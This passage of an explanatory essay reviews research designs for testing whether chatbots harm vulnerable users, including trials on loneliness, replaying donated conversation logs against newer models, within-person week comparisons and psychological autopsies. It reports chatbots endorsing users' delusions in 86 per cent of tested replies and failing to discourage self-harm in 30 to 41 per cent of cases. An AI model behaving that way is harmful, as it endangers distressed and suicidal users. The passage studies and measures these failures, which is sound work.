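Trials have measured loneliness and mood instead. The most informative, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and met more people in person. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly. Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but the participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity and were willing to stop for pay, so they may have little in common with the people in the lawsuits.

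Other trials have found little or no overall harm:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. The updated abstract reports no significant effects of those assignments. Heavier users fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.
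- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.
- In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people given a purpose-built well-being tool than in the control group. The tool had no significant effect on negative feelings.

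None of this is strong evidence that chatbots are safe for suicidal people, because trials usually exclude them. Suicide is also too rare for an ordinary trial to detect an effect on it. At the world average rate, a group of 100,000 people would have about nine suicides in a year. Even if a chatbot doubled that to 18 in a second group of the same size, the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can experiment more easily on the chatbot than on the user. Peart and colleagues put the same five signs of distress into a 21-turn conversation, either all in one message or spread throughout. Four models rarely met support workers' standards when the signs were spread out, but met them in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs came together. Since nothing else changed, the spacing must have caused the difference. The users were scripted, so the experiment cannot show how a worse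 reply affects a real person.

### Replaying a log against other models

Legal records could supply real conversations for such tests. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used donated logs this way in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, gave a newer model the original exchange up to each user message, and had another model judge its reply. They went back to the original transcript before testing the next message.

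The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86 per cent of the replies tested. The later model GPT-5.4 did so in 16 per cent. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose model is known, but when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it showed such behaviour in only 50 per cent. They had chosen the conversations because the replies were harmful, and a second attempt by the same model will often be less bad. Measured against the rerun, the improvement is about 35 percentage points, compared with 70 when measured against the original replies. A lawyer who replayed only a client's worst exchanges on a newer model would exaggerate the progress in the same way.

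The length of a conversation also affects how a model responds. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30 per cent of the time, and this rose to 41 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Short extracts from a complaint are therefore a poor basis for replaying the conversation.

In a lawsuit, replaying the transcript could help show whether a safer reply was feasible, especially if the replay included other models available at the time. It would not show that the safer reply would have saved anyone, because the user's next message in the transcript was a response to the original reply.

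### Comparing weeks in one person's life

Another design compares a person's final week with an earlier week of their own. Age, upbringing and long-standing illness are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference. Suppose researchers had logs for 60 people who died by suicide. If 30 had used a chatbot heavily only in the final week, 10 only in the earlier week and 20 equally in both, the ratio would be:

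30 ÷ 10 = 3

Heavy use would have tripled the odds of suicide that week if nothing else had changed, but something else usually has. For example, a person may use the chatbot more in the final week simply because their illness is getting worse.

Interruptions unrelated to the user's mood would make a better test. A service outage, for example, interrupts everyone's use at once. Confiscating a phone is a less useful test because parents may do it when they are already worried, as Sewell Setzer's did five days before he died.

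Deletion could also create a false rise in recorded use before a death. If OpenAI preserved an account on the day of the death, its servers could still hold chats deleted in the previous 30 days but not those deleted earlier. A person who had chatted and deleted at a steady rate all year would appear to have used ChatGPT much more in the final month.

### Psychological autopsy

Suicide researchers have long used psychological autopsies to reconstruct the last months of a person's life. They interview relatives, friends and doctors and read the dead person's records. In a structured version, they ask the same questions about every death. Lawyers in lawsuits already gather much of this material through depositions and medical records, although protective orders may keep it from researchers.

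In a chatbot case, one team could date the changes in the person's sleep, mood and relationships without seeing the chat log, while another coded the log without knowing about the person's life. Comparing the two timelines would be a fairer way to test whether the person's life or the conversations changed first than having one expert read everything with the lawsuit in mind.

Relying on relatives' memories would still be a weakness. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, people writing about someone else reported a loss of insight more often than people writing about themselves, by 38 percentage points. Either group may have been right, since deluded people often cannot tell that they are deluded, but after a death only the relatives' account is available.

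To tell whether the dead users' conversations were unusual, the researchers would also need comparison cases, such as people with similar illnesses who used chatbots and did not die by suicide. Lawsuits are a poor place to find such people because plaintiffs sue only when they believe a chatbot did harm. Health services could help recruit living patients instead.
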